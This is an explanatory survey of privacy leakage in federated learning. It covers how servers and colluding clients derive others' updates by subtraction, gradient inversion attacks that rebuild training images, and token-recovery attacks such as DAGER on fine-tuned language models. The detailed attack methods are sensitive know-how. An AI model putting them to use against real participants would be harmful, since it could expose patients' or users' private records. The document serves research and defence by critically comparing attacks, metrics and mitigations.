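# Privacy leakage from shared weights and gradients in federated learning, and the case for protecting the model

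## What do participants in federated learning send, and who can see it?

Federated learning lets several parties train one machine-learning model together while each keeps its own data. The parties exchange information about the model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced the name at Google in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, with phones in mind. The phones, called clients, do the training, and a central server coordinates them. Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026) report in *Toward provably private learning from federated data* that Google has since trained next-word prediction for its Android keyboard this way, and that Apple has trained speech recognition for Siri. They also mention hospitals that train on each other's medical records and banks that build fraud detectors together.

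The appeal of federated learning is probably easiest to see in medicine. A disease may affect many patients in total, but their records sit in separate health systems, and cost, privacy and regulation keep anyone from pooling them, as Boutros (2026) explains in *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning*. Federated learning moves the model instead of the records. But each hospital computes what it sends from those records, so privacy depends on how much of them a recipient can reconstruct.

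### One round among three hospitals

Suppose hospitals A, B and C want a model that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. They hold 1,000, 3,000 and 6,000 labelled scans. The model is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic whose result depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights, or parameters. Training means adjusting them. The training program runs a batch of scans (fifty, say) through the network, measures the error, and works out for each weight how fast the error would change if that weight went up a little. This list of rates, one per weight, is the gradient. The program then moves every weight a short way in the direction that lowers the error:

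new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate is a small number that sets the length of the step.

*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, a survey by Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), breaks a training round into five steps. The server selects clients. It sends them the global model's current weights and a training program. Each client runs the program on its own data. The server collects and averages the results. It then uses the average to update the global model. A model for phones typically takes between 500 and 10,000 rounds to train.

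The average gives more say to clients with more data. If client k holds nₖ of the n training examples and ends up with weights wₖ, then

new global model = Σₖ (nₖ / n) × wₖ

Hospitals A, B and C have shares of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. One weight starts at 0.500 in the global model. Training moves it to 0.480 at A, 0.520 at B and 0.450 at C, so the new global value is 0.1 × 0.480 + 0.3 × 0.520 + 0.6 × 0.450 = 0.474.

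McMahan and colleagues described two versions of the procedure. In the simpler one, FedSGD, each client computes one gradient on its data and sends it to the server, which averages the gradients and takes the step. The result is the same if the clients take the step themselves and return weights for the server to average, because they all start from the same global model. FedAvg, short for federated averaging, uses this second form but lets each client take many steps before returning its weights. A client that goes through its nₖ examples E times in batches of size B takes E × nₖ / B steps, so hospital C, with five passes and batches of fifty, takes 600. In McMahan and colleagues' experiments, FedAvg needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds than FedSGD, which matters when the clients are phones on slow connections.

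### Subtracting one model from the next

A client can therefore return either a gradient or a set of weights, and it is tempting to think that the weights are the safer thing to send. Phong and Phuong (2018), in *Privacy-Preserving Deep Learning via Weight Transmission*, listed sharing weights in place of gradients among the distinguishing features of their privacy-preserving systems. By itself the substitution hides nothing from a party that also has the weights from which the client started. Turn the training formula around and it reads:

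gradient = (old weights − new weights) / learning rate

With a learning rate of 0.1, hospital A's gradient for the weight above is (0.500 − 0.480) / 0.1 = 0.2. The server can do this calculation for every weight in the network because it sent out the old weights, receives the new ones, and normally distributes the learning rate as part of the training program. From here on, "update" means either a gradient or the difference between a client's weights before and after its local training.

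Several local steps blur the picture. After T steps on the same data, Ghosh and Bhattacharya (2026) write in *A Path Integral Surrogate for Multi-Step Gradient Inversion in Federated Learning*, the difference equals the learning rate times the sum of T gradients:

old weights − new weights = learning rate × (g₀ + g₁ + … + g_T₋₁)

Each of those gradients is computed on a slightly different model, and the server sees only the first and last models. Dividing the difference between them by the learning rate and by T gives the average gradient over the local steps. That average may not point in the same direction as the gradient at the old global model, which complicates data reconstruction, according to *NL-SME* (2025). Early attacks treated the average as a single gradient, and their reconstructions got worse as T grew, according to *Surrogate Model Extension (SME)* (2023). Newer attacks try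 to model the hidden path between the first and last models. Not knowing the learning rate is less of an obstacle, since dividing by it only rescales the update, and the attack by Ghosh and Bhattacharya compares directions and ignores length.

Clients can also learn about each other's updates by subtraction. Hospital A receives the global model at the start of every round, so it can subtract successive versions to get the weighted average of everyone's updates. In the example, the weight fell from 0.500 to 0.474, a drop of 0.026. Hospital A knows that it contributed 0.1 × 0.020 = 0.002, so B and C together contributed the remaining 0.024. *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning* (Melis, Song and colleagues, 2018) bases its attacks on this calculation. With only two participants, the remainder is the other participant's update alone.

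Participants in a larger group can do the same by colluding. If A and B pool what they know, they can also remove B's contribution (0.3 × −0.020 = −0.006), which leaves 0.030. Dividing that by C's share of 0.6 gives 0.050, exactly the amount by which C's training lowered the weight, even though C sent its update only to the server.

### Who sees what

The table assumes that the procedure has no added protection. It also assumes that the eavesdropper can read the traffic, which ordinary encryption of the connection prevents.

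| Party | What it sees | What it can work out |
|---|---|---|
| Server | Every global model, and each client's update or weights | Each client's update, separately, in every round |
| Another client | The global model in the rounds it joins, and its own update | The other clients' combined update, if it sees two successive models |
| Eavesdropper on one client's connection | The global model on its way in, the client's weights on their way out | That client's update |
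| User of the finished model | The final weights, or only the model's answers | No single update; only what the finished model itself gives away |

The parties in the first two rows are not equally dangerous, and researchers distinguish them by whether they follow the protocol. An honest-but-curious party follows it and studies whatever it legitimately receives. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) specifies that an honest-but-curious server does not change the model, the error measure or the training procedure. A malicious server may send different models to different clients, or add components to the model that make the returned updates easier to decode. *Dealing Doubt* (Shi, Kotevska and colleagues, 2024) catalogues such attacks. The 2025 paper sets them aside partly because they leave anomalies that clients can detect, but someone has to look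 for those anomalies. Daly and colleagues acknowledge that in Google's earlier phone system, owners could check the software on their own device only "with substantial effort" and could not verify what the server ran.

The distinction between curious and malicious participants is less clear than the names suggest. In one attack by Melis and colleagues, a participant trains its local copy on both the shared task and the private trait it wants to detect in other people's data, then submits the resulting update as normal. Because every message is well formed, this participant is still honest-but-curious in the cryptographers' sense, even though it has steered the shared model towards its own purpose.

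Clients may also be more realistic attackers than servers. Yue, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Byzantine Outside, Curious Inside*, argue that servers usually run in controlled environments, whereas an adversarial client is easier to introduce and harder to notice. How far this holds depends on the clients. Avent and colleagues distinguish cross-silo federated learning, where typically 2 to 100 organisations train together, from cross-device federated learning, where the clients are phones or other devices and may number in the billions. A hospital takes part in round after round and sees the whole sequence of global models. A phone will probably join only one round per training task, alongside 50 to 5,000 others, so it sees one global model and can't compute how the model changed between rounds. An attacker would need phones in consecutive rounds to do that, and would then get only an average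 over many clients' updates. In the cross-silo setting, Avent and colleagues expect other clients to be a bigger concern and outsiders a smaller one, because often only the participants receive the finished model.

A claim that a system "preserves privacy" means little unless its designers say which observers it protects against. *Local Layer-wise Differential Privacy in Federated Learning* (2026) assumes a trustworthy server and curious clients. *MedHE* (2025), a design for healthcare, assumes a curious server and a passive eavesdropper on the network, and does not cover malicious clients. A hospital that chose between them based only on the word "private" would not know which observers it was protected from. *Combining Homomorphic Encryption and Differential Privacy in Federated Learning* (2026) is more careful. It compares what each kind of observer can access and judges the system by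 the view that reveals the most.

### The original privacy claim

McMahan and colleagues knew that updates carry information, but claimed that they "will never contain more information than the raw training data" and will generally contain much less. They added that the server has no reason to store updates after applying them and does not need to know which client sent each one.

The first half of the claim follows from the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. It states that no calculation on data can add information about whatever the data describe. If a hospital computes its update from a patient's scan and a global model that the server already has, then anyone who studies the update can learn at most what they could have learned from the scan. This is a real advantage over copying every scan to a data centre, but the theorem would still hold if the scan could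 be perfectly reconstructed from the update.

No theorem supports the claim that an update generally contains much less information than the training data, and the size of an update doesn't support it either. One image network in the same paper has 1,663,370 weights, and its gradient has one number for each. The handwritten digit images it learns from have 784 pixels each, so one gradient has room for about two thousand of them. Even when most of the information is lost, what remains may be the part that matters, since a diagnosis takes up very little space compared with an X-ray.

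McMahan and colleagues gave a counterexample themselves, in a footnote. If a simple text model has a separate weight for each word in the vocabulary, and a phone returns the total gradient over everything its owner has typed, the gradients for words the owner never used are zero, because those words had no effect on the error. The non-zero entries therefore show exactly which words the owner typed. They thought that the sum of many gradients from a denser network would be harder to attack, "though attacks are still possible". Later researchers recovered whole sentences, word for word, from the updates of language models.

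Later writers repeated the claim with caveats. Ma, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Safeguarding Privacy and Security in the Framework of Federated Learning*, repeat it almost word for word, but warn in the next paragraph that adversaries may still reconstruct the raw data approximately. Avent and colleagues also repeat it, then state that the basic scheme offers "no formal guarantee of privacy". Google eventually changed the definition, which in *Advances and Open Problems* had required that raw data stay with the client. *Federated Learning in Practice* (2024) defines the field by privacy principles instead. In the system that Daly and colleagues describe, phones upload the training data itself, encrypted so that only approved programs in isolated hardware can read it. In the older system, phones uploaded gradients, which the server could read directly unless Google added further protection,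 such as a protocol that lets the server see only their sum.

### Three things to protect

The first is personal attributes, which are facts about people that someone can infer without seeing any record. Being in a dataset can be such a fact. Melis and colleagues point out that if a model was trained on patients with a certain disease, finding out that a person's record was among them reveals something private about that person.

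The second is the local data, meaning the scans, messages or transactions. Most people think of this when they hear that the data never leave the hospital. It is a separate goal from the first because an attacker may learn an attribute from an update too blurred to reconstruct an image from.

The third is the model, whose weights may be valuable to whoever paid for the training. Under the standard procedure, every client receives a full copy in every round. Some designers already treat this as a problem. Daly and colleagues note that OpenFL, a system from Intel, runs the clients' part of the training inside isolated hardware partly to protect the model as intellectual property.

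Seeing the model also helps an attacker exploit the other two. Hospital A could isolate its partners' combined update only because it could read two successive global models. An attacker who tries to rebuild records from an update also needs the weights, to check what update a guessed record would have produced. Ma and colleagues wrote in 2019 that reconstruction is a danger especially where the model's architecture and parameters are not fully protected. Hiding the weights from the clients would stop them from subtracting one global model from the next, but it would not limit the server, which receives each client's contribution directly.

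## Can images be rebuilt from the updates of the models people actually use?

The simplest way to recover a training record from an update is division. A fully connected layer, a basic building block of neural networks, multiplies its input values by weights, adds up the results and adds a constant called the bias. If the layer processes a single training example, the gradient for each weight is the input value times the gradient for the bias, so dividing one by the other gives back the exact input. Image networks usually have dozens of layers that blend and discard detail, so the division fails on an ordinary update from one of them, and an attacker has to search for the image instead. Researchers agree that this search, called gradient inversion, works on small images and simple networks, but they disagree about whether it works on the models a hospital or phone maker would deploy.

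### Guessing until the gradients match

The attacker is usually the server, which has the weights it sent out and the update that came back. It also knows the size of the images and roughly how many the client used. The search then goes like this:

1. Fill an image with random pixels and pick a label for it.
2. Run the image through the model and compute the gradient it would have produced.
3. Measure how far this gradient lies from the one the client sent.
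4. Work out, for every pixel, whether making it brighter or darker would shrink the gap, and nudge it that way.
5. Repeat several thousand times.

The fourth step uses the same calculus as training, but here the weights stay fixed and the pixels move. Written as a formula, the attacker looks for

the image x and label y that minimise distance( gradient(x, y), observed gradient )

For example, suppose a model with two adjustable numbers, w and b, predicts w × x + b, and its error is the squared difference between the prediction and the right answer. Let w be 1, b be 0 and the right answer 0, and let the client's private record be x = 3. The gradient entry for w is then 2x², or 18, and the entry for b is 2x, or 6. An attacker who guesses x = 2 computes 8 and 4, sees that both are too small, and raises the guess until it reaches 3. A record of −3 would also give 18 for w, but it would give −6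 for b, so the second entry rules it out. A real attack adjusts its guess in the same way, but it has millions of gradient entries to match and, for a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, 150,528 unknown values to recover.

### From Deep Leakage to diffusion models

Ligeng Zhu, Zhijian Liu and Song Han published this procedure in *Deep Leakage from Gradients* in 2019. They measured the gap as the sum of the squared differences between gradient entries, and they searched for the image and its label together. According to *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Huang, Gupta and colleagues, 2021), the method recovered accurate pixels from batches of up to eight small images but failed on high-resolution images and on larger networks that use ReLU. ReLU is an activation, a function that a network applies to its intermediate results. It turns negative numbers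 into zero and is standard in many image networks. The networks in the 2019 attack used an older activation, the sigmoid, which smoothly maps every number to a value between 0 and 1.

The next improvement, iDLG (2020), works out an image's label directly from the gradient. The last layer of a classifier has a set of weights for each class. Training on one image raises the score of the correct class and lowers all the others, so the gradient for the correct class has the opposite sign from the rest. An attacker can read the label from the signs and search only for the pixels. The method is weaker when a batch contains several images of the same class because, as Huang and colleagues point out, the signs then show which classes are present but not how many images belong to each.

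Later in 2020 Jonas Geiping and three colleagues changed how the attacker measures the gap. Gradients shrink as a model learns, and a comparison that depends on their length becomes unstable, as Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Cracking Federated Privacy*, explain. Geiping's team compared only directions, using cosine distance. They also added a penalty called total variation, which sums the differences between neighbouring pixels. The penalty is small for most photographs and large for random speckle. With g for the gradient of the guess and g* for the client's, their attack minimises

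1 − (g · g*) / (‖g‖ ‖g*‖) + α × total variation of the guess

where α sets how much smoothness counts. This recovered a single high-resolution photograph from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, or up to 100 low-resolution ones.

GradInversion, published by Hongxu Yin and colleagues in 2021, exploited batch normalisation, which many networks use to rescale a layer's inputs by the mean and variance of the current batch. An attacker who has those figures can penalise any guessed images that would produce different ones. The attack also ran several searches at once and pulled their results towards each other. Yin's team tested it on batches of up to 48 ImageNet photographs, though Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Gradient Leakage Attacks*, call the largest reconstructions low in fidelity.

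Smoothness and layer statistics describe a picture only crudely. Other attacks search only among the pictures that a trained image generator can produce. In their review *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"), Du, Hu and colleagues (2024) found that this helps with larger images and batches, because there are fewer possibilities to try. It helps less when the client's images differ from the ones the generator was trained on. For example, a generator trained on ImageNet photographs did badly on guitars drawn as art or cartoons.

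Diffusion models, which create images by removing noise step by step, are a newer source of such knowledge. *GUIDE* (Carletti, Foggia and colleagues, 2025) uses one to clean up reconstructed images. The attacker first runs an existing attack on public images similar to the client's, such as photographs of other people's faces, and trains a diffusion model to turn the noisy reconstructions into the originals. The attacker then applies this model during the attack on the real client. The method improved one measure of perceptual similarity by up to 46%, and the paper shows clearer pictures from an update computed on 256 images at once. That update came from VGG-16, a 2014 network whose very large fully connected layers the underlying attack exploits.

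Knowledge learned from public faces makes a result harder to interpret, because a sharp reconstructed face may take some features from the client's update and others from the public faces. Carletti and colleagues acknowledge that theory does not guarantee that the reconstruction matches the client's data.

### Different images, nearly the same gradient

In the two-number model, a single gradient entry left two possible records. Du and colleagues prove more generally that if a batch contains more numbers than the network has weights, at least one other batch produces exactly the same gradient. ResNet-10, a small image network, has about 4.9 million weights, and 33 colour photographs at 224 × 224 pixels contain more numbers than that. Du and colleagues expect attacks to fail well below this limit, because many gradient entries carry little information and attackers have limited computing power.

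Fan and colleagues think that researchers too readily blame failed reconstructions on ambiguity, meaning that different images could produce the same update. Most tests give the attacker far more equations than unknowns. ResNet-10 gives over 6,000 equations per unknown for a single handwritten digit, and still gives 48 for a batch of 128 digits. With that many equations, the true image is very probably the only one that matches the update exactly.

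Fan and colleagues also checked whether the noisy pictures that older attacks return are real alternative solutions. On a small network, the iDLG attack ended with a gradient about 0.15 to 0.2 away from the target. Adding noise of up to 16 brightness levels out of 255 to every pixel of the true images moved the gradient by less than 0.1. The attack had therefore stopped far from any solution, which they attribute to the search's safe step size being tiny and constantly changing.

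However, even if only the true image matches the gradient perfectly, many poor likenesses match it almost as well. Viktor Valadi and five co-authors found this in the 2026 version of *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*. They gave the attacker an unrealistic advantage by starting the search from the true image with random noise added. They tested modern networks adapted to CIFAR-10, a set of photographs only 32 pixels wide. On one network, Swin-T, the attack recovered the image from any starting point. On three others (ViT-B/16, MaxViT-T and ConvNeXt-T), it succeeded only if about 40% or more of the pixels were already right. On ViT-B/16 and MaxViT-T, the search sometimes moved away from the true image while its gradient match improved.

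Valadi and colleagues conclude that the gradients of such networks don't contain enough information to rebuild the image. Their experiment shows only that minimising the gradient gap is a poor way to search for the image on these networks, even from a good starting point. A different method might still do better, so this failure doesn't prove that the information is missing.

### Scores that reward the wrong picture

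Researchers can't inspect every reconstruction by eye, so they score how closely each one matches the original. The most common score is PSNR, which expresses the average squared pixel error in decibels. At 20 dB the typical pixel is wrong by about a tenth of the full brightness range, and at 10 dB by about a third. SSIM compares brightness, contrast and structure, and equals 1 for identical images. LPIPS compares features that a neural network extracts from both images, and a lower score means a closer match.

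SSIM scores can overstate how much of an image has been recovered. Fan and colleagues report an average SSIM of 0.68 for images of lung and colon tissue and describe it as 68% similarity. But when three volunteers judged whether each reconstruction strongly overlapped in meaning with the original, only 20.4% passed. A rival attack's score was not much lower, at 0.55, but only 0.35% of its images passed.

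A reconstruction can also score well while getting the part of the image that matters wrong. Du and colleagues reconstructed photographs of clocks with the right outline but the wrong time. In other pictures, they recovered the background but not the numbers or text. A reconstructed X-ray that showed the ribs but not the lesion would score well on most measures but reveal little about the patient's diagnosis.

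PSNR can also score a recognisable reconstruction too low. Zhu and colleagues found that some reconstructed faces were shifted slightly sideways. Because PSNR compares pixels position by position, such a shift lowers the score sharply, even when the face is easy to recognise. Carletti and colleagues replaced the usual measures with DreamSim, a score designed to agree better with human judgement. But DreamSim measures resemblance, which an attack can increase by adding realistic detail from public images, without learning anything more about the client.

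The studies also use different standards for success. Du and colleagues call small CIFAR images with an LPIPS above 0.1 nearly unrecognisable, while Zhu and colleagues present faces with an average LPIPS of 0.445 as visually recognisable. LPIPS values for tiny and full-sized images may not be comparable, but anyone who applied Du and colleagues' threshold to Zhu and colleagues' study would reject its main result.

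### Labels, statistics and training mode

Many disputes over how realistic these attacks are concern information that a client need not share. Huang and colleagues examined the code of Geiping's attack and found that it received the client's labels, as well as the mean and variance of the private batch at every batch-normalisation layer.

Huang and colleagues then withheld each in turn. Without the statistics, the best version of the attack had to estimate them. It still recovered a batch of sixteen CIFAR-10 images, with some detail missing, but it produced nothing recognisable when the batch was a single ImageNet photograph. Quality also fell when the attacker had to work out the labels of sixteen images. The researchers noted that attackers do not need the statistics if the network has no batch normalisation, or normalises with fixed values.

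The second of those cases resembles the inference mode of a batch-normalisation layer. In training mode, the layer rescales each image using the other images in the batch, so the gradient depends on all of them together. In inference mode, which is meant for finished models, it uses stored averages instead. Images are much easier to rebuild in inference mode, and according to Valadi and colleagues, most successful attacks in the literature rely on it.

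In their own tests on ResNet-18, a common network with skip connections (shortcuts that carry a layer's input past it), the attack recovered images in inference mode but failed in training mode when the layers were in their usual order. A variant that normalises before each activation and convolution, instead of after, leaked images in training mode too, although it has the same depth, width and overall capacity.

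### Five modern networks on one photograph

Valadi and colleagues also tested networks designed for ImageNet at the usual 224 × 224 pixels, under conditions that favour the attacker. Each update came from one image, the attacker knew its label, and the researchers switched off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training. They used an automatic tuning program to find the combination of photograph, from five candidates, and attack settings that leaked most on Swin-T. They then attacked that photograph 30 times on every network, retuning the settings for each network.

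| Network | SSIM | What the reconstruction showed |
|---|---|---|
| Swin-T | 0.387 | Coarse shapes and colours, partly recognisable |
| ConvNeXt-T | 0.343 | Weak traces of overall colour |
| SwinV2-T | 0.338 | Weak traces of overall colour |
| MaxViT-T | 0.214 | Almost entirely noise |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.017 | Almost entirely noise |

The partial success and the first failure differ in SSIM by only 0.044, so the verdict depends on looking at the images. Elsewhere in the paper, a ResNet-18 reconstruction with an SSIM of 0.054 counts as a success because it kept some recognisable structure.

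When the client used two images instead of one, the reconstruction from Swin-T also degraded to noise. The attack failed on YOLOv8-nano, a network that finds objects in photographs, until Valadi and colleagues replaced the network's main modules with simpler blocks and switched it to inference mode.

Valadi and colleagues attribute the lower leakage of newer designs to their first layers. ViT-B/16 cuts an image into squares of 16 × 16 pixels and condenses each one immediately, so little fine spatial detail reaches the rest of the network. Earlier studies that reported successful attacks on such networks often changed the size of these squares or fed tiny images to networks built for large ones. Adapting ConvNeXt properly to small images raised its accuracy by about 13 percentage points, and the attack still failed.

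Du and colleagues also found that a network's design affects how well an attacker can reconstruct images. Their results suggest that skip connections, which help to train deep networks, also give the attacker more routes from the gradient back to the image. Removing any one of them from ResNet-18 or ResNet-34 made reconstruction much worse, especially when the connection was near the input. In GoogleNet, an older network, the gradient of a single block with 2.27% of the weights gave a better reconstruction than the full gradient.

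The design of the ImageNet test biases it toward showing the most leakage on Swin-T, because Valadi and colleagues picked the photograph that leaked most on that network. A different photograph might have leaked more on ConvNeXt or ViT. One photograph from a pool of five is also weak evidence for ranking the networks, although preliminary trials on other images had pointed to Swin-T as well.

Four of the six authors work for Scaleout Systems, a federated learning company that benefits if customers worry less about this attack. Part of the authors' stated motivation is a Swedish hospital project that ended after a regulator warned about such reconstructions. This does not make the results wrong, and others can check them because the attack code is public.

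### Two attacks that report success

FedLeak, an attack by Fan and colleagues, makes two main changes to the search. It matches only the half of the gradient entries with the largest values, assuming that the small ones mostly add noise. Before each step, it also computes the direction to move from a point slightly further along and blends it with the direction from the current guess. If the two directions conflict, a full step would overshoot, and blending shortens it. A full attack took about 20 minutes on one high-end consumer graphics card.

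Fan and colleagues chose the test conditions after reviewing published federated systems and industrial software. They used batches of 16 to 64 and networks with pre-trained weights, and gave the attacker neither batch statistics nor knowledge of the client's data. On sixteen CIFAR-10 images, the FedLeak attack reached 23.1 dB, compared with 9.9 to 11.3 dB for three older attacks. It reached 19.0 dB on 64 ImageNet photographs and 22.2 dB on 64 images of skin lesions.

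Zhu and colleagues found that attacks also depend on how the network's weights are set before training. Some starting weights produce gradients with more zeros, and reconstructions get worse as the zeros increase. Their attack first matches the direction of the gradient, with extra attention to the non-zero entries, then matches the sizes of the entries. On single images and ResNet-18 with one of the difficult starting settings, it reached 47.7 dB on CIFAR-10, compared with 25.5 dB for the best older attack. On full-sized faces, it reached 20.6 dB, compared with 14.8 dB.

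An appendix by Zhu and colleagues weakens the claims of realism for both FedLeak and their own attack. They ran FedLeak's published code and found that it replaces the network's ReLU activations with sigmoids, the choice that made the first attack of 2019 work. Du and colleagues had found separately that removing ReLU from a small network makes reconstruction easier. The appendix also states that FedLeak's code runs the network in training mode, whereas the test framework behind Zhu and colleagues' own main results normally uses inference mode. FedLeak therefore succeeded in the realistic mode but on an unusual network. Zhu and colleagues' attack used an ordinary network, but it succeeded in the unrealistic mode.

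FedLeak did much worse when Zhu and colleagues ran it in their own test framework, where networks keep their ReLU activations. On sixteen CIFAR-10 images with pre-trained weights, it scored 12.0 dB, about half the 23.1 dB that Fan and colleagues report. The comparison isn't exact, because Zhu and colleagues used ResNet-18 instead of ResNet-10 and had to adapt the code to their image sizes. They also report that FedLeak beat their own attack when they ran FedLeak unmodified in its original setting.

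FedLeak's published code also differs from the paper's algorithm in that it adjusts a network that generates the image instead of adjusting the pixels, according to Zhu and colleagues.

### Batch size and local steps, study by study

The table lists what each study varied. The decibel figures show the trend within each study, but they can't be used to rank the studies because the images and networks differ.

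| Study | Images per batch | Local steps | Networks | What came back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | 1 to 100 | 1 to 10 | Nine, mostly from the ResNet, VGG and Inception families | Good copies of small images after one step; failure after two to four steps in most tests |
| Valadi and colleagues | 1, and 2 for Swin-T | 1 | Five modern ImageNet networks, ResNet-18, YOLOv8-nano | A partial copy from Swin-T with one image; noise with two |
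| Fan and colleagues | 16 to 64 | 1 to 12 | ResNets, DenseNet, MobileNet, ViT | Tissue images at 18.4 dB after one step and 13.6 dB after twelve |
| Zhu and colleagues | 1 to 32 | 1 to several | ResNets, DenseNet, MobileNet | Recognisable faces from small batches; no clear gain over older attacks from 16 images up |

Every study that varied the amount of local training found that more of it protects the client, since the server then sees only a sum of gradients. Du and colleagues prove that the reconstruction error grows with every extra local step, at least for a simple network that sorts inputs into two classes. In their tests on four CIFAR-10 images, LPIPS rose from 0.02 after one step to 0.12 after two and 0.25 after eight. Telling the attacker the client's batch size made almost no difference. In a test by Zhu and colleagues, the score for a single face fell from 21.6 to 15.0 dB when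 the client took a second step.

Fan and colleagues measured the same decline but concluded that one pass through the local data, twelve steps in their case, is "insufficient to safeguard" clients. By their own scale, though, a score between 10 and 15 dB means an attacker can recover the meaning of only a small portion of the images. Whether that is acceptable depends on the data. A hospital has a problem if one in five tissue images is recognisable, although a blurred slide with no name attached is less damaging than a blurred face.

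### Which disagreements are real

Studies disagree about batch size mostly because they test different networks. Swin-T stops leaking at a batch of two images, while ResNet-18 in inference mode still leaks recognisable faces with a few more. FedLeak's success with 64 images would contradict these results if it held for ordinary activations, but the only published attempt to reproduce it with ReLU fell well short.

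The conflicting results on transformers, the family of networks that includes ViT, are harder to dismiss. Fan and colleagues report 15.6 dB for 32 tissue images on a ViT, while Valadi and colleagues recovered only noise from ViT-B/16, even with a single photograph and a set-up much more favourable to the attacker. The images may explain the difference, since a tissue slide is mostly pink and purple and a blur of the right colour can score fairly well. Changes to the network may also explain it, because earlier successes on ViT-B/16 turned out to use non-standard settings. Running FedLeak on an unmodified ViT-B/16 would help to settle the question.

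Researchers also disagree about whether deeper networks leak more. In Fan and colleagues' tests, going from 10 to 34 layers raised the attacker's score by 1.2 to 1.9 dB, while Valadi and colleagues list shallow networks among those that leak more. A deeper ResNet also has more skip connections, so the extra leakage Fan and colleagues measured may come from those rather than from the added layers.

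Newer evidence goes against Du and colleagues' finding that attacks work only in the early rounds. In their tests with VGG-11, for instance, scores stayed below 10 dB after about 15 of 100 rounds. Zhu and colleagues attacked a ResNet-18 at five stages of training, up to 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and averaged about 33 dB. Fan and colleagues found that their attack worked best on a network with random weights, but that its success hardly changed after the first several rounds. A client therefore can't count on joining late for protection, at least if it sends the gradient of a single image and its network runs in inference mode.

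Studies also differ on how well simple defences work. Clients often round their gradients to save bandwidth, and Du and colleagues report that rounding each entry to 2 bits defeated the strongest attacks on CIFAR-100 with at most a 5% loss of accuracy. Fan and colleagues found that rounding stopped FedLeak only at a setting that left the model about 10% accurate. They tested 32, 16, 8, 4 and 1 bits on tissue images, but not 2, so the studies do not conflict directly. Adding random noise is the other common defence, and how much is needed is also in question.

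None of these four studies tested a reconstruction after more than twelve local steps. Hospital C in the earlier example takes 600 steps per round, so on the evidence so far, a server that only follows the protocol would have little chance of rebuilding one of its scans. A phone that holds a handful of photographs and sends the gradient of a single small batch is much closer to the conditions in which the attacks succeed. Zhu and colleagues list mobile devices with little data per round among the cases where the leak is worst.

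## Can private text be recovered when a language model is fine-tuned?

Organisations that want a language model to learn from their own documents usually fine-tune one, which means they take a model that someone else has trained on a large amount of text and continue training it on those documents. Hospitals or law firms can do this together through federated learning. Recovering text from the updates they share is a different problem from recovering a photograph.

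A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary. For each token, the model stores a row of numbers, the token's embedding, in a table called the input embedding matrix. The length of each row is the model's hidden dimension, d, which is 768 in the smallest GPT-2 and 4,096 in Llama 2 7B. The embeddings pass through a stack of layers, and the model then uses an output embedding matrix, also with one row per token, to score every token that might come next.

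### Why gradient matching struggles with words

The image attacks work by gradually adjusting pixels, but an attacker can't change the word "cat" slightly towards another word. The attacker can gradually adjust embeddings, which are numbers, but the search tends to stop at points that don't match any real token. The attacker also has to find the order of the tokens. *FedSpy-LLM* (Meerza, Wang and Liu, 2026) gives the example of "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog", which contain the same words.

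TAG (2021) adapted gradient matching to language models by giving more weight to the layers closest to the input. LAMP (2022) alternated between adjusting embeddings and rearranging words into fluent text. FILM (2022) listed the words in the data, then used a language model to assemble them into sentences.

*DAGER* (Petrov, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2024) compared TAG and LAMP on GPT-2 using ROUGE-1, which measures the single-word overlap between the recovered and original text, with 100 for a complete match. When the gradient came from one short sentence, TAG scored 7 and LAMP 73. When it came from eight sentences, LAMP's score fell to 9.

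### A word list in the embedding gradient

The embedding matrices can reveal which words a text contains without any search. McMahan and colleagues described this leak in their footnote, noting that words a client never used have a gradient of zero. When a language model has separate input and output matrices, the non-zero rows in the input matrix's gradient correspond exactly to the tokens that the client fed into the model.

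In *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients During Federated Learning* (2026), Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues identified 866 of the 921 different tokens in 128 sentences from their combined gradient, with no false positives. They used Pythia-160M, a small open model with separate input and output embedding matrices. The missing tokens probably occur only at the end of a sentence. During training, the model predicts the last token but never uses it to predict another, so that token's row in the input matrix gets no gradient.

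GPT-2 and many other small models use one matrix both to represent input tokens and to predict the next token, which makes it harder to tell from the gradients which tokens were in the private text. The model gives every token in the vocabulary some probability of coming next, and training adjusts all of those probabilities, so almost every row of the matrix has a non-zero gradient. Shrikanth and colleagues had to work from the 4,096 rows with the largest gradients. They found 875 of the 906 tokens, but about four in five entries on their list were wrong.

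Clients can also stop this leak by freezing the embeddings (leaving them unchanged during fine-tuning and sending no gradient for them). Meerza and colleagues describe this as standard practice in federated fine-tuning. Freezing the embeddings doesn't stop leaks from the other layers.

### Testing every token in the vocabulary

DAGER, the attack by Petrov and colleagues, relies on words being discrete. The attacker checks whether each token in the vocabulary could have helped produce the gradient, instead of searching for an embedding.

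The check depends on how a model's attention layers work. These layers combine information from different tokens, and they begin by multiplying the embeddings by weight matrices. For such a matrix,

gradient = Zᵀ × E

where Z has one row for each token in the text, containing its embedding, and E contains the error signals at the layer's output. Every column of the gradient is therefore a weighted sum of the embeddings of the tokens in the text.

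Suppose a model has a hidden dimension of 3 and the text has two tokens, with embeddings (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 1). In any weighted sum of these, the third number equals twice the first plus the second. Each column of the gradient is such a sum, such as (2, −1, 3). An attacker who sees enough columns can work out this rule and test each token in the vocabulary against it. A token with embedding (3, 1, 0) fails because its third number would have to be 7. Geometrically, the columns span a plane that contains the embeddings of the real tokens. In a model with hundreds of dimensions, a wrong token's embedding is very unlikely to lie in the span of the columns.

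But if the text had a third token, with embedding (0, 0, 1), the weighted sums could be any three numbers, so every token in the vocabulary would pass. The test therefore stops working once the number of tokens in the data reaches the hidden dimension.

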